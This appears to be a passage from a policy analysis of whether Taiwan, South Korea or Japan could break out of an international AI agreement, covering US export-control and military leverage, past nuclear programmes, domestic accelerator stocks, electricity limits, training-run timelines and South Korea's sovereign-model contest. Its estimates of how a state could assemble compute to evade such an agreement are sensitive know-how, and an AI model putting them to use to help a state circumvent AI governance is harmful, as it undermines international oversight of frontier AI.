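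The gap is in the fourth step, because the rule for advanced computing is aimed at China and other countries that the United States considers a risk, and doesn't apply to a Taiwanese accelerator that stays in Taiwan. To cover such chips, Washington would have to add Taiwan to the rule or put the organisations behind the breakout on its Entity List, which names foreign buyers that need special permission. It could then restrict movements within Taiwan, since the regulations define a transfer as any change of user or use within a country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* extends the provisions for some listed organisations to unfinished wafers, which would matter in Taiwan because most of the useful stock there is still on the production line.

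New rules can take effect quickly. The December 2024 rule took effect three days before its official publication, although companies had until the end of the month to comply with the part on HBM. In January 2025 the United States extended its licence requirement for AI chips to the whole world. Buyers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan kept their access because Washington had put the three on a list of 18 allies eligible for an exemption, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration later rescinded the rule, but Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, argues that it had already signalled to other countries that Washington could control their access to computing power.

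Companies in these states already help to enforce American export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries and packaging companies extra procedures for checking orders for advanced chips. In the best-known case, the United States restricted TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020 on the grounds that TSMC relied on American equipment, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei, one of its largest customers, that September, four months after the announcement.

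TSMC complied because it wanted to keep its American machines and customers. CSIS notes that the United States doesn't expect Chinese companies in China to obey the newer rules, and that the rules mainly affect companies in allied countries, which risk legal and financial penalties. If Taiwan's government ordered TSMC to ignore American law, the law alone couldn't stop TSMC's production lines.

The United States could cut off Taiwan's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It already restricts the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix sell to China, which it can do because both companies use American machines to make it. If it also banned shipments to Taiwan and the Korean companies complied, Taiwan would run out of HBM in one to three months. Its EUV machines would probably last longer than that. Banning HBM shipments may therefore be the quickest way for the United States to stop Taiwan from producing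 accelerators.

### Military protection and pressure from China

All three states also depend on the United States for their defence. It has defence treaties with Japan and South Korea and keeps tens of thousands of troops in each. Taiwan, which has the most accelerators of the three, has no such treaty. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for sales of defensive weapons but doesn't oblige the United States to fight.

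China claims Taiwan as its territory and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. A breakout would give China a better pretext for doing so. If China had signed the agreement that Taiwan was breaking, it could present a blockade as enforcement, which the United States would find harder to oppose. Taiwan's government would have to weigh this risk before taking any chips.

China can also apply some economic pressure. It supplies nearly all of the world's gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and its germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center. TSMC kept growing during that period. Helium may be a more serious weakness. Chip factories need it, and Qatar, which produces 34% of the world's supply, had to stop production in 2026 because of the war in Iran. Stocks and other suppliers can cover such shortages for a time, but sanctions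 would make it harder for a state to buy from those suppliers.

### The nuclear programmes that Taiwan and South Korea gave up

The United States has used its position as protector to stop two of these states from building nuclear weapons. In the early 1970s South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions there. He arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials threatened to block loans for a nuclear power station and to reconsider their whole relationship with South Korea. South Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up the French plant in January 1976, a little over a year after American officials became alarmed.

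Taiwan took longer to give up its nuclear weapons programme, which it began after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It later bought a research reactor from Canada well suited to making plutonium. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 to stop work on separating plutonium, but it secretly resumed. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. Washington then demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor, and Taiwan did so within months. At the time, Taiwan relied on American fuel for the nuclear power stations that produced a large part of its electricity.

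These cases are good evidence that both states will abandon a major military project when the United States threatens their security and energy supply. Taiwan gave way even though it no longer had a defence treaty to lose. But its broken promise of 1976 suggests that pressure works only if someone can check whether the state has complied.

The comparison with AI is weakest on speed. South Korea took more than a year to give way, and both countries were still many months or years from a bomb. If Taiwan could install even the low estimate of the chips on its production lines, it could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks. The result would also be harder to undo. The United States was able to get a reactor dismantled and its fuel shipped away, but anyone with access to a trained model can copy it onto a few drives and hide them.

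Nor did the United States need anything that the two nuclear programmes made. Nobody in Washington lost money when Taiwan's reactor closed.

In 1988, however, the United States gave Japan long-term consent to separate plutonium for its power stations, and Japan now owns more than 40 tonnes, most of it stored in Britain and France. American governments have accepted this because they trust Japan not to build a bomb. They might likewise tolerate an ally that could break out of an AI agreement, and object only if it tried to do so.

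### Why the United States might hesitate

The dependence is mutual. The United States gets most of its advanced chips from Taiwan, and the Stimson Center uses the common term "silicon shield" for the resulting American interest in the island's safety. If ASML stopped servicing TSMC's machines, American companies would lose their supply of phone and server processors as well as AI accelerators. Cutting off South Korea would similarly damage the supply of memory.

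This would give Taiwan little protection if it kept every accelerator, because the United States would already have lost the chips it cared about most. A smaller breakout would be harder to punish. A tenth of the accelerators in Taiwan's low estimate could finish the same run in five months. Taiwan could keep that many and export the rest on time, and Washington would have to decide whether to risk those exports by punishing it. The United States would probably start with narrower measures, such as sanctioning the laboratory that had the chips or delaying arms sales. Those might work, but they would take time, and the run could finish first.

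American governments are trying to reduce their side of this dependence. Under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide those companies with $250 billion in credit. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term. Taiwan called moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible", according to a February Reuters report cited by the Stimson Center. Meeting 40% of American demand would require a smaller shift, but that goal is still a long way off, with one Arizona factory running.

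South Korea is moving less of its chip production to the United States. In 2024, SK Hynix announced plans for a $3.9 billion plant in Indiana that would stack and package HBM from the second half of 2028. The plant would still depend on Korean factories for the memory chips, its most important component.

The Stimson Center argues that closer business ties with Taiwan could strengthen America's interest in defending it. These ties also give Taiwan more to lose from a breakout, because the United States could seize each new factory built in Arizona. As production there grows, the United States would be hurt less by cutting Taiwan off. These effects are unlikely to change the balance much before 2030, because most of TSMC's advanced capacity should still be in Taiwan at that point.

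### If all three states acted together

If Taiwan, South Korea and Japan left an agreement on the same day and pooled their output, South Korean memory would keep Taiwan's packaging lines running, TSMC would keep sending base chips to SK Hynix, and Japan would supply both with wafers and photoresist. At Taiwan's estimated rate, they could make between 11 million and 23 million H100-equivalents in six months. That is comparable to Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, though the stock has since grown and many of those chips are faster than an H100.

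They would still lack:

- **EUV machines and their parts.** No company in the three states makes a replacement for ASML's machines or Zeiss's optics.
- **Parts for American machines.** Tokyo Electron sells alternatives to some of these machines, but fitting one into a working production process would take months of tests.
- **New accelerator designs.** The three could copy Nvidia's current chips for as long as the masks lasted, but their own designers are years behind and use American software.
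- **Some raw materials.** They would have to find gallium, germanium and helium in countries that might be enforcing sanctions.
- **A protector.** Japan and South Korea would be risking their alliances with the United States, and Taiwan its best hope of help against China.

The worst of these shortages would probably take months to stop production, so on materials and machines alone a joint breakout looks feasible for half a year or more. It is much less plausible politically, because three governments would have to plan it in secret, and Japan and South Korea took nearly four years to settle their dispute over the 2019 export restrictions. The United States could also offer to restore its protection to any one of them that left the group. If South Korea accepted, Taiwan would again have only the memory chips already on the island.

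## The chips and electricity each state has at home

The third premise is that a state can install its accelerators and supply them with electricity. On the earlier low estimate, Taiwan could keep about a million accelerators from its production lines, but it has nowhere to install most of them. South Korea and Japan have larger electricity grids than Taiwan but far fewer accelerators.

Accelerators already running in a domestic data centre are available on the first day of a breakout. Those on order might never arrive, since the United States could stop Nvidia from delivering them. Many announced projects have no firm orders. The table shows the position in late 2026, as far as public figures allow.

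| | Installed | Ordered or under construction | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, public | 1,760 H200s and 144 Blackwell GPUs in Nano 4 | None known | 23 MW of computing by 2029 |
| Taiwan, private | Most of a national total of roughly 30,000 GPUs | 10,000 GPUs at a Foxconn centre | More than 10,000 GPUs, possibly including Foxconn's |
| South Korea, public | About 13,000 GPUs bought in 2025 | 9,704 GPUs, due in service by mid-2027 | 15,000 AI chips at a national centre in 2028 |
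| South Korea, private | Most of a national total of roughly 65,000 GPUs in 2025 | No clear figure | About 210,000 GPUs by 2030 |
| Japan, public | About 8,200 GPUs in three research computers | None known | 27,500 GPUs for the Noetra consortium |
| Japan, private | Most of a national total of roughly 40,000 GPUs | B300 servers at Datasection | SoftBank sites of 1 GW and 150 MW |

### Taiwan's public and private clusters

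Taiwan's fastest public computer is Nano 4, which the National Center for High-performance Computing (NCHC) runs in the southern city of Tainan. It has 220 servers with eight H200s each and two racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs, according to the Taipei Times. TRT World's *Taiwan opens major new cloud facility, advancing island's 'sovereign AI' plan* gives the same totals. NCHC launched the machine on 1 June and planned full commercial service from July (NCHC, 2026). On the low estimate of Taiwan's output, the island's packaging lines take about an hour and a half to complete as many accelerators as Nano 4 contains.

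NCHC's director-general, Chang Chau-lyan, told the Taipei Times that a limited budget had put Taiwan slightly behind in advanced computing. Academic researchers, the government and industry each get a third of the machine, but in a breakout the government could take all of it.

The public target for 2029 is also modest. NCHC's *Realizing Sovereign AI under the New Ten Major AI Infrastructure Projects* (2025) says the centre will expand its computing capacity to 23 megawatts (MW) across two sites, enough for about 8,500 current accelerators. The second site, at Shalun in Tainan, should have 120 MW of power capacity, but NCHC intends to let companies install their own systems there. That spare capacity might matter more to a breakout than the government's own machines.

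Private companies own most of Taiwan's accelerators. A Foxconn subsidiary, Visionbay.ai, began commercially operating a 5 MW cluster of Nvidia B300s in July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai subsidiary begins commercial operations of 5MW AI cluster* (2026). Foxconn hasn't given a chip count, but 5 MW is enough to power nearly 2,000 B300s. Customers were already using more than 90% of the cluster.

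Foxconn's larger project has been slower. The Standard's *Foxconn Nvidia US14 billion Taiwan supercomputing cluster to be ready* reported that a 27 MW centre would be ready by the first half of 2026. In June 2026, NVIDIA said the 10,000-GPU centre was still under construction. Chuang's *Taiwan turns to Stargate playbook* gives a date of 2027 and contrasts the centre with the digital ministry's target of 140 GPUs by the end of 2026.

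The ministry now relies on private money. In April 2026 it announced a scheme under which companies build, own and run computing centres and give public bodies and researchers some of the capacity free or at a discount. Applicants must invest at least NT$300 million and provide 15 petaflops at 32-bit precision, according to the ministry, MODA. A little over 200 H100s would meet the computing requirement. Central News Agency's *NDC* (2026) reports that companies had applied by late May and that the government expected to sign the first contract by the end of the year.

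In September the minister, Lin Yi-jing, said the scheme should add more than 10,000 GPUs' worth of capacity within a year. This figure may include some of the same chips as Foxconn's 10,000, because Chuang reports in *MODA encourages Taiwanese firms to invest in computing power* that Foxconn submitted a project proposal.

The national total of 30,000 comes from Lin's predecessor, Huang Yen-nun, who put Japan's at 40,000 (*MODA project aims to boost private investment in computing power*, Focus Taiwan, 2026). Huang was arguing that Taiwan had fallen behind and gave no breakdown by chip type. Huang also compared both totals with the 260,000 GPUs South Korea plans to have by 2030, which makes the present gap look much larger than it is.

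### South Korea's purchases and the 260,000-GPU plan

The South Korean government bought about 13,000 GPUs in 2025. The Korea Herald reports that the first 4,336 it distributed were 2,296 H200s and 2,040 B200s. For national projects, 6,120 B200s are reserved. The whole purchase equals about 28,000 H100s if each B200 counts as 2.5 H100s and the remaining chips have the same mix as the first 4,336.

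In 2026 the government chose three cloud companies to buy and run another 9,704 GPUs for 2.08 trillion won. Segye Ilbo's *정부, 2조원 GPU 사업자로 네이버클라우드·삼성SDS·엘리스그룹 선정* lists them as 7,688 B300s, due to enter service by the end of the year, and 2,016 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, due in the first half of 2027. The companies keep 3,328 of the B300s for their own use.

The original plan was to buy 15,000 B200s. The science ministry says the smaller number of newer chips has the computing power of about 19,000 B200s, according to OhmyNews' *'2조' 규모 AI GPU 사업자로 네이버클라우드·삼성SDS·엘리스그룹 선정*. That probably overstates their value for training, because the newer chips improve most on low-precision calculations. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s and a Rubin as four, the purchase adds about 27,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the nearly 48,000 implied by the ministry's figure.

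Some B300s are already running under a separate programme. Samsung SDS has supplied them to universities and state research institutes since 20 July, according to Edaily's *삼성SDS, 국가 AI 연구용 GPU 인프라 공급… B300 클러스터 최초 투입* (2026).

The plan for 260,000 GPUs dates from October 2025, when Nvidia agreed to supply 52,000 to the government, 50,000 each to Samsung, SK and Hyundai, and 60,000 to Naver, South Korea's largest internet company. Press estimates at the time put the country's stock at roughly 65,000. In June 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said Nvidia had promised South Korea top priority, including for orders beyond the 260,000 (Seoul Shinmun's *한국, 엔비디아 AI 가속기 ‘베라 루빈’ 최우선 공급받는다* (2026)).

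Most of the 260,000 chips are still only planned. In November 2026 Bae said Nvidia had reaffirmed its commitment after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, but The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026) gives the commitment as "up to" 260,000. The government's purchases so far and the 15,000 chips for the National AI Computing Centre total about 38,000. Even if all the centre's chips counted towards the government's share of 52,000, it would still be about 14,000 short.

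The largest Korean projects are private. SK Telecom plans a cloud on the scale of a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, with the first site opening in 2027. Naver will start with 55 MW at its existing data centre in Sejong and later expand towards a gigawatt (Avcioglu, 2026). Naver's first stage could run about 20,000 Blackwell GPUs, and a full gigawatt could run about 370,000, more than the whole national plan. Neither company has shown that it has the chips or the electricity for a site that large.

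### Japan's research computers and commercial clusters

Japan has more computing capacity in public research centres than Taiwan does. Its largest public AI machine, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 H200s and belongs to the national research institute AIST. Miyabi, which the universities of Tokyo and Tsukuba run together, has 1,120 GPUs of the H100's generation, and the Institute of Science Tokyo's TSUBAME 4.0 has 960 H100s. Fugaku, once the world's fastest supercomputer, uses general-purpose processors and is poorly suited to training large language models.

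Fugaku's successor, FugakuNEXT, is due around 2030 and will use Nvidia GPUs. It is intended for scientific computing, according to TechSpot's *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs*. The article also describes the planned Noetra machine, which would have more than three times as many GPUs as the three research computers combined but has no firm opening date.

SoftBank has the largest known commercial cluster. It said in 2025 that it had more than 10,000 GPUs, including over 4,000 Blackwells, and it planned to start renting out GPU capacity in October 2026 (ServerNews' *SB Energy подаст заявку на IPO в США*). A smaller company, Datasection, has begun receiving B300 servers at a new site, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection deploys Nvidia B300 GPU servers to Japan's first AI data centre*. SoftBank and the three research computers account for only about 18,000 of Huang's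 figure of 40,000. Many of the rest probably belong to smaller cloud companies and American ones such as Microsoft and Amazon, which would be unlikely to cooperate with a breakout.

### How long a large training run would take

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was 5×10^26 FLOP, which Epoch AI gave for xAI's Grok 4. With the same assumptions as before, 10^15 operations a second and 40% efficiency, the work required is

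$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{10^{15}\times0.4\times86{,}400} \approx 1.45\times10^{7}\ \text{H100-days}$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Dividing by the number of H100-equivalents in a cluster gives the length of the run. The table counts each Blackwell as 2.5 H100s and each H200 as one. Because the types of chip in the Taiwanese and Japanese national totals are unknown, it counts all of those as H100s.

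| Chips used | H100-equivalents | Time for 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nano 4 | 2,100 | 19 years |
| ABCI 3.0 | 6,100 | 6.5 years |
| Taiwan's estimated total | 30,000 | 16 months |
| Japan's estimated total | 40,000 | 12 months |
| South Korean government purchases, 2025 and 2026 | 55,000 | 9 months |
| Naver's planned 60,000 Blackwells | 150,000 | 14 weeks |
| South Korea's planned 260,000 Blackwells | 650,000 | 22 days |

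Only the first two rows describe single clusters that exist today. The chips in the national totals are spread over many sites and owners, and some are older than the H100. Moving them into one building would take months, and training across several sites would reduce efficiency below 40% unless the links between them were very fast. The 22-day figure is based on five Korean buyers, four of them private, combining all their chips.

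The largest training runs of 2026 are probably bigger than Grok 4's. Epoch AI found that the computation in frontier runs had grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate the largest runs by late 2026 would be several times the size of Grok 4's. A run ten times the size of Grok 4's would take more than seven months on 260,000 Blackwells and nearly two centuries on Nano 4.

Better algorithms work in the other direction. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If the halving time is *T* and a state starts its run after waiting *t* months, the computation it needs to match the original model is

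$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/T}$$

With an eight-month halving time, a run on Nano 4 that started after one year would take under seven years, and one that started after two years would take about two years and four months. The fastest plan would be to wait nearly three years and then train for just under one, for a total of almost four years. Waiting helps only a state with very few chips. A state with 40,000 H100-equivalents would gain nothing by it, because its run would take about a year even if it started immediately.

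The state would also need to know the better algorithms. Laboratories keep many of them secret, and an agreement that restricted AI research would slow their development. Even after four years, Nano 4 would only have matched a model from 2025. The state could still break a strict agreement, since Nano 4 could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in two weeks.

Taiwan and Japan could each, in principle, attempt a run of this size without their chip industries, by seizing the accelerators in their own data centres and training for a year or more. Taiwan could shorten the training itself to weeks by using the chips on its production lines, if it could power them.

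### How much electricity an accelerator needs

An accelerator in a data centre also needs electricity for its share of the ordinary processors, network and cooling. Foxconn's 27 MW for 10,000 GPUs works out at 2.7 kilowatts (kW) each, as does the 40 MW that 한 gives for the 15,000 AI chips at South Korea's computing centre. Noetra's 140 MW for 27,500 Rubins works out at about 5 kW each, though the Rubin is a faster chip and the site may include room for expansion.

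The low estimate of Taiwan's production stock is about a million accelerators. At 2.7 kW each, they would need about 2.8 GW, or 7% of the island's peak demand of roughly 41 GW. The high estimate would need more than 10 GW, about a quarter of peak demand, which Taiwan couldn't supply without shutting down much of its economy. If South Korea kept sending memory, new accelerators would need at least another 2.4 GW every month, and electricity would limit the breakout long before Taiwan ran out of chips.

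A smaller breakout is much easier to power. A tenth of the accelerators in the low estimate would need about 280 MW, less than 1% of peak demand, and could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in five months.

### Taiwan's grid and its gas

Lin said in September that electricity for the private computing scheme "should not be a problem". That is believable for 10,000 GPUs, which need about 27 MW, but it is little evidence that there would be enough electricity for a million.

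Power companies keep some capacity idle in case a large plant fails. Taipower, Taiwan's state-owned electricity company, considers a reserve above 10% of demand comfortable. A 10% reserve would be about 4 GW at the summer peak, which looks like enough for the low estimate, but a government that used most of this reserve would risk blackouts. In August 2017, the sudden loss of one gas-fired plant cut power to millions of households.

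Reserves are thinnest on summer evenings, after solar panels stop generating but before demand falls. A training run can handle this better than a chip factory, because the operators can save the model's progress and pause. If the cluster stopped for four hours every evening, the run would take 20% longer.

Cutting chip production could also free some electricity. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's supply, or about 3 GW on average. Taiwan would have little reason to keep making logic chips for AI once its packaging lines ran out of HBM, and halving TSMC's electricity use would free enough for about 550,000 accelerators. But this would do enormous damage, because it would also stop production of the phone and computer chips that fund TSMC and give other countries a reason to hesitate before punishing Taiwan.

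Taiwan may take longer to deliver electricity to where data centres need it than to generate it. In 2024 Taipower stopped approving new data centres above 5 MW in northern Taiwan, where the grid was already strained. Developers have turned to the south, but 3DTested's *taiwan announces 3bn spend on ai island ambitions* describes slow expansion of power lines there and a shortfall in offshore wind. The article is a weak source for a claim about a national grid, though it is consistent with Taipower's decision. It also mentions GMI Cloud's plan for 7,000 Blackwell chips using 16 MW.

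Commercial data centres are slow to build. Chief Telecom started work on a 16 MW data centre in central Taiwan in the autumn of 2026 and expects to open it in the second half of 2028, according to Telecompaper's *Chief Telecom to invest TWD 3.3 billion*. The site could hold some 6,000 accelerators. A government could build faster by skipping planning procedures and converting factories that already have heavy power connections, but it would still need transformers, cooling equipment and people to install them.

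Fuel is also a problem for Taiwan, which imports more than 95% of its energy. Nearly half of its electricity comes from natural gas, which arrives by ship as a chilled liquid. The law requires gas reserves equal to only about 11 days' use, rising to 14 days in 2027. Coal stocks usually last more than a month.

Taiwan also gave up nuclear power, which would be harder to blockade because a reactor runs for about 18 months on one load of fuel. Its last reactor, Maanshan 2, closed in May 2025 when its licence expired. It could have powered about 350,000 accelerators. In a referendum that August, about three-quarters of voters supported restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Taipower has since worked on a restart, but it expected the safety checks alone to take one and a half to two years, so the reactor would probably come back too late for a breakout in 2027.

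Qatar supplied about a third of Taiwan's gas before the war in Iran. The war stopped Qatar's helium production and interrupted its gas exports. TSMC's profits kept growing, so the chip factories evidently still had electricity. But Taiwan could buy replacement gas on the world market, and sanctions or a blockade would make that far harder.

Even a complete blockade might not stop a small cluster. Wind, solar and hydroelectric plants produce about 12% of Taiwan's electricity, or 4 GW on average, and a 280 MW cluster would need about 7% of that. But the government would have to supply the cluster while rationing electricity to homes and hospitals, and a five-month run would last far longer than the gas reserves.

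### Electricity in South Korea and Japan

South Korea's peak demand is about 97 GW, more than twice Taiwan's, and 26 reactors supply nearly a third of its electricity. Some of its generating capacity is unused because plants on the east coast can generate about 18 GW, but the power lines to the cities around Seoul can carry only about 11 GW. A data centre built beside those plants could use electricity that the lines can't carry.

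The main delay is the grid connection. Since June 2024, a new site that needs 10 MW or more has had to pass an assessment of its effect on the grid. The company building the National AI Computing Centre applied to the state utility, KEPCO, for its 40 MW about two years before the centre's planned opening. In 2027, before the centre opens, the company will offer some computing from Samsung SDS's existing data centres. Existing sites are also the quickest option for a breakout, so Naver's 55 MW expansion in Sejong is more relevant than the distant gigawatt plans.

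Japan has the largest grid of the three, with peak demand of around 160 GW. By early 2026 it had restarted 15 of its 33 usable reactors. But the supply isn't always where developers want it, and new data centres near Tokyo can wait years for a grid connection. In 2025 SoftBank began building a data centre campus at Tomakomai, on Hokkaido, partly to use the island's renewable electricity. It hopes the campus will eventually reach 1 GW.

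Converting an existing factory can avoid some of the wait. The telecoms company KDDI bought part of a former Sharp television-screen factory near Osaka in April 2025 and opened a data centre there nine months later, in January 2026. The building and its power connection already existed. SoftBank plans a 150 MW data centre on another part of the site. All three states have electronics factories they could convert in a similar way, though KDDI's centre was much smaller than a breakout would need.

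South Korea and Japan import most of their fuel. South Korea's compulsory gas reserve covers only about nine days, while Japanese power companies usually hold two to three weeks' supply. Their reactors and coal plants would keep running without gas, so the governments could protect a training cluster by cutting power to other users. Australia and the United States are among the main gas suppliers to all three states. If both stopped deliveries, the gas shortage would probably cause problems sooner than a lack of spare parts for EUV machines.

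### How many accelerators each could power within a year

As a rough upper estimate, a government that treated a breakout as an emergency might, within a year, connect new data centres with a combined load of 2.5% of its grid's peak demand. For Taiwan this would be about 1 GW, and the fastest plan for a site of that size takes 12 months. South Korea would need to build more than two such sites at once, and Japan four.

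| | Peak demand | 2.5% of peak | Accelerators it could power | Accelerators it might have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 41 GW | 1.0 GW | 380,000 | About 1 million, mostly from production lines |
| South Korea | 97 GW | 2.4 GW | 900,000 | Perhaps 100,000 |
| Japan | 160 GW | 4.0 GW | 1.5 million | About 40,000 |

The 2.5% figure is a judgement, and ordinary construction would deliver far less. In 2027, the projects with known sizes would add about 10,000 accelerators at Foxconn's centre and 20,000 at Naver's first stage. Still, the table shows that South Korea and Japan could each connect more electricity than their accelerators would use, so a shortage of accelerators would limit them first. Any additional accelerators would have to come from Taiwan.

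Taiwan would spend most of its breakout time connecting 1 GW. Its 380,000 accelerators would equal about 760,000 H100s on the low assumption and could finish 10^27 FLOP in about five and a half weeks. If construction took a year, the whole breakout would take a little over 13 months. A smaller breakout, with 280 MW and a five-month run, would take nine months if Taiwan matched the four-month record for building a frontier data centre, and 14 months if construction took as long as KDDI's conversion. If every accelerator in the low estimate were already running, Taiwan would need only two weeks.

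Taiwan could shorten the wait by building the data centres before a breakout. A site such as Shalun has an ordinary commercial purpose, and 120 MW of power and cooling would not be evidence of a plan to break an agreement. Empty halls with far more electricity than their tenants needed would be more suspicious.

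## The domestic model developers and what they have achieved

The fourth premise is that a state with enough chips and electricity still needs people who can train a frontier model. Nobody in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan has trained one yet. South Korean companies have come closest. They have trained large models themselves, but these score well below the best Chinese ones. Japan has capable developers, but its largest public project is mainly about AI for robots. Taiwan's best-known models are adapted from American ones.

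### South Korea's competition

In June 2025 the South Korean government announced a contest to develop language models that Korean organisations could train, change and run without a foreign laboratory. The contest also tests the fourth premise, because the government gave several teams money and chips, made them train their models from scratch and evaluated the results about every six months.

Fifteen groups applied, and in August 2025 the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI (a subsidiary of the games company NCSoft) and the start-up Upstage. Kan and colleagues put the total public budget at about $350 million. In addition to funding computing, the government spent about $45 million on data in the first round, mostly on books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could use. It also gave each team about $2 million to buy its own data.

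Benchmarks were worth 40 points out of 100, expert reviews 35 and user tests 25. NC AI finished last in the first round and was due to be the only team eliminated. But in January 2026 the government also disqualified Naver, because its model used vision and audio encoders from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. An encoder is a separate network that turns pictures or sound into numbers a language model can process.

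Naver said it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. According to Kan and colleagues, the rules on foreign components were unclear until the teams had submitted their models. The government then decided that teams could copy a foreign design but had to train every component themselves. The disqualification is therefore weak evidence about Naver's ability, and a government trying to break out quickly wouldn't care where the encoders came from.

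The government filled the empty place with Motif Technologies, a start-up founded in February 2025, then eliminated it from the contest in August 2026, although Motif had by far the best independent test score. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, praised Motif's technology but said it did less well on usability. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain in the contest. In a breakout, South Korea could also draw on the engineers at Motif and Naver, so counting only the three remaining companies understates the expertise it has.

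### How good the Korean models are

The independent score comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines nine tests of coding, scientific reasoning and multi-step tasks into one index. The table uses the August 2026 version. Scores for the four Korean entries come from Segye Ilbo, those for Google, OpenAI and MiniMax from Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘독파모’ 후발주자 모티프의 이변*, and those for Kimi K3 and the first K-EXAONE from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE*. The Korean models use only some of their parameters for each word they process, so the table gives both the total and the number used per word. Most of these figures come from 서 (2026), *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*.

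| Model | Developer | Parameters, total (active) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | – | 60 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google, United States | – | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI, United States | – | 52 |
| Motif 3 | Motif (eliminated) | 314 billion (13 billion) | 47 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax, China | – | 45 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 250 billion (15 billion) | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion (33 billion) | 35 |
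| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 billion (37 billion) | 31 |
| K-EXAONE, first round | LG AI Research | 236 billion (23 billion) | 22 |

Neither of the two American models is its maker's strongest, so the gap to the American frontier is larger than the table shows. The index is also an imperfect measure of the Korean models, because it tests them in English and because a team that knows which tests count can train for them. Segye Ilbo describes a dispute in South Korea about such training and mentions companies that sell data designed to raise benchmark scores. Even allowing for some inflation, Motif's result is impressive for a company 18 months old.

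The largest of the four new models scored lowest. LG AI Research made it by adding layers to the first K-EXAONE, widening them, and training the enlarged model further. LG AI Research's *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B* reports that signals in the deeper layers grew out of control until the engineers capped them. Segye Ilbo suggests that LG spent so much of the round stabilizing the model that it had too little time for post-training, the stage that teaches a trained model to follow instructions, use tools and finish long tasks. A laboratory that had trained models of this size before would probably have lost less time.

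LG improved quickly once it turned to post-training. In November 2026 it released K-EXAONE 2.5, which had eight more weeks of training and raised its score on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, from 16.9 to 74.6. That is almost level with the 74.9 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). These are LG's own measurements. 이, in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, adds that the DeepSeek model is lightweight and that China's GLM-5.3 still beat K-EXAONE 2.5 on three of four tests.

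The score of SK Telecom's A.X K2 depends heavily on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2* gives the model 9 on a later version of the index, well below the median of 23 for open-weight models of similar size. The 9 isn't comparable with the earlier 35 because most of the tests changed.

### What happened to the 95% target

The contest originally aimed for a model with about 95% of the performance of the world's best. If the August index is a fair guide, that required at least 57 points, the score needed to come within 5% of Kimi K3. The best surviving team had 37. Index points aren't proportional to capability, but that team would fall short of 95% under any reasonable conversion.

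In August, Ryu said the gap to the best models had narrowed since the first round. By the autumn, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, he was saying it had widened since April, when the American laboratory Anthropic previewed its model Claude Mythos. Korean models did improve over the year. But while the first K-EXAONE ranked seventh among the world's open-weight models in January, according to The Korea Herald's *LG's K-Exaone breaks into global top 10 AI rankings*, a successor three times its size scored about half as high as Kimi K3 seven months later.

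The government hasn't formally dropped the target, and it will still choose the contest's two finalists in February 2027. But their models are now supposed to approach the level of widely used open-weight models and serve particular industries, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

It is hard to say how much of the shortfall is due to a lack of skill, because the teams also had very few chips. In the second round, the government provided around 768 Nvidia B200s, apparently to each team. Running continuously for six months, these could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. No laboratory could have reached the 2026 frontier with that much compute. The contest shows that at least four Korean teams can train a competent large model from scratch, but not what they would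 do with a hundred times the compute.

### The frontier AI project

The South Korean government has also concluded that the contest's approach is too small. In May and June 2026 it consulted about ten experts from AI companies, who reportedly agreed. It now plans a separate project, starting in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, ten times the contest's budget.

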